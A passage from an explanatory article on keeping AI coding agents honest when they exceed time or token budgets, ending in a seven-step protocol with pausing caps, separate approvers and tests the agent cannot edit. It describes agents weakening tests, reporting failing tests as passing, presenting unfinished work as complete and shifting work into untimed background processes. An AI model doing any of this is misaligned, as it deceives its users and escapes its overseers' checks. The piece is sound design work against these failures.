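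Somebody still has to decide whether to raise the cap. In Claude Tag, which takes requests in chat channels, Claude stops at the monthly spending limit and tells the requester that it couldn't finish. According to Anthropic, the requester can then ask an administrator for a higher limit. The agent therefore doesn't make the decision, though most of Ramp Labs' separate approvers did little or no better than chance.

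A cap should also come from better evidence than the agent's forecast. For its task budgets, Anthropic advises developers to run a representative sample of jobs with no budget and record how many tokens each one uses. It recommends starting with the 99th percentile, which 99 out of 100 such jobs would stay within. If the agent refuses work or stops too soon, it recommends raising the budget before changing anything else. The same approach would suit a cap if the new job resembles those in the sample.

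Errors in a token count can put pressure on an agent that has plenty of tokens left. If a program resends the whole conversation and also subtracts the tokens already used from the budget, the countdown falls too quickly and Claude may wrap up early. But once the harness has replaced the conversation with a summary, the program has to pass on the remaining amount, or the count will restart from the full budget. These mistakes concern the second link, because they give the agent a false belief about how late it is.

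### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also publish general principles for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A missed estimate is usually one of those situations, because few users say in advance what an agent should do if it exceeds its estimate.

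The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the Spec includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about, and care includes doing work that people can rely on. An agent that follows these values wouldn't report failing tests as passing or present a half-finished migration as complete. But the values alone don't determine whether it should stop at minute 60 with a partial result or continue to minute 75.

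In the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out two relevant provisions of OpenAI's Model Spec. The model should ask for clarification when it needs to, which favors telling the user about a delay and letting them choose what to do. It also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, which would rule out moving work into an untimed background process. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character and virtue.

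Both documents describe intended behavior, so a user can't infer from them what a model will do when it is late. Specific instructions, such as Ozer and Nti's permission to leave a test failing and subaud's quality rules, are better supported by evidence.

### A protocol for the 60-minute migration

The designs can work together. Suppose the user wants the library migration done this afternoon and has a harness that can pause runs and execute tests.

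1. **Agree on the work.** The agent proposes a plan. The user adds which tests have to pass, and which may change because they check the old library's exact error messages.
2. **Get a range from a separate session.** A fresh copy of the model reads the code and estimates 60 minutes. Fable 5.1 typically missed by a factor of 2.6 in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study, so the user plans for anything between 23 and 156 minutes. The session doing the work doesn't see the estimate.
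3. **Set the cap separately.** The user has no records of similar jobs and sets the harness to pause at 180 minutes. The agent learns that a pause will keep its work.
4. **Check at minute 50.** The harness runs the tests and finds that a third still fail. It makes a copy of the conversation, tells the copy how much time has passed, and asks for a range for the remaining work or "impossible". The copy answers 20 to 60 minutes. The harness sends the answer to the user and discards the copy, so the new number doesn't become a target either.
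5. **Let somebody else decide about extra time.** If the run reaches 180 minutes, a colleague looks at the log and the test results, without relying on the agent's opinion of its progress. The colleague can extend the run, reduce the scope or end it.
6. **Check completion from outside.** At minute 85 the agent reports that it has finished. The harness runs a copy of the agreed tests from a place where the agent can't edit them. The job stays open until they pass and a person has checked anything they don't cover.
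7. **Don't penalize an announced overrun.** The agent's instructions state that running late is acceptable if it says so, that it must not weaken tests to save time, and that it should list anything unfinished. Nobody rates the agent by how closely it met the estimate, since a steep penalty for running over, like the one in the three-rate rule, would bring the pressure back.

Putting the question to a copy of the conversation at minute 50 applies the method of *BAGEN* to a live run. The question can't affect the work, but it uses extra tokens. When Ouyang and colleagues collected repeated forecasts, the forecasts used more tokens than the work did, which is a good reason to have one checkpoint instead of fifty.

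| Part | Link it is meant to break | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed plan | A shortcut looks cheaper | Agents followed more commitments with Waypoint, in a small study without time estimates |
| Range | The estimate is too low | On recorded runs, where most ranges missed |
| Estimate hidden from the worker | The number is binding | Used to measure forecasts, but not to prevent shortcuts |
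| Cap that pauses | A shortcut looks cheaper | One product demonstration |
| Checkpoint | The estimate is too low | On recorded runs, where warnings of failure came late |
| Separate approver | A shortcut looks cheaper | With models as approvers, and mostly poor results |
| Tests the agent can't edit | A shortcut looks cheaper | Common in benchmarks, but partial work can pass |
| No penalty for an announced overrun | A shortcut looks cheaper | Cheating stopped when an instruction allowed a failing test, but nobody has tried it with overruns |

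Nobody has tested the whole protocol, and on a short job it could take more time than it saves. Reviewing and revising a Waypoint plan took 18 minutes on average, close to a third of the agent's 60-minute estimate. For small jobs, a user could keep just the protected tests and the instruction that finishing late is acceptable, which add very little time.
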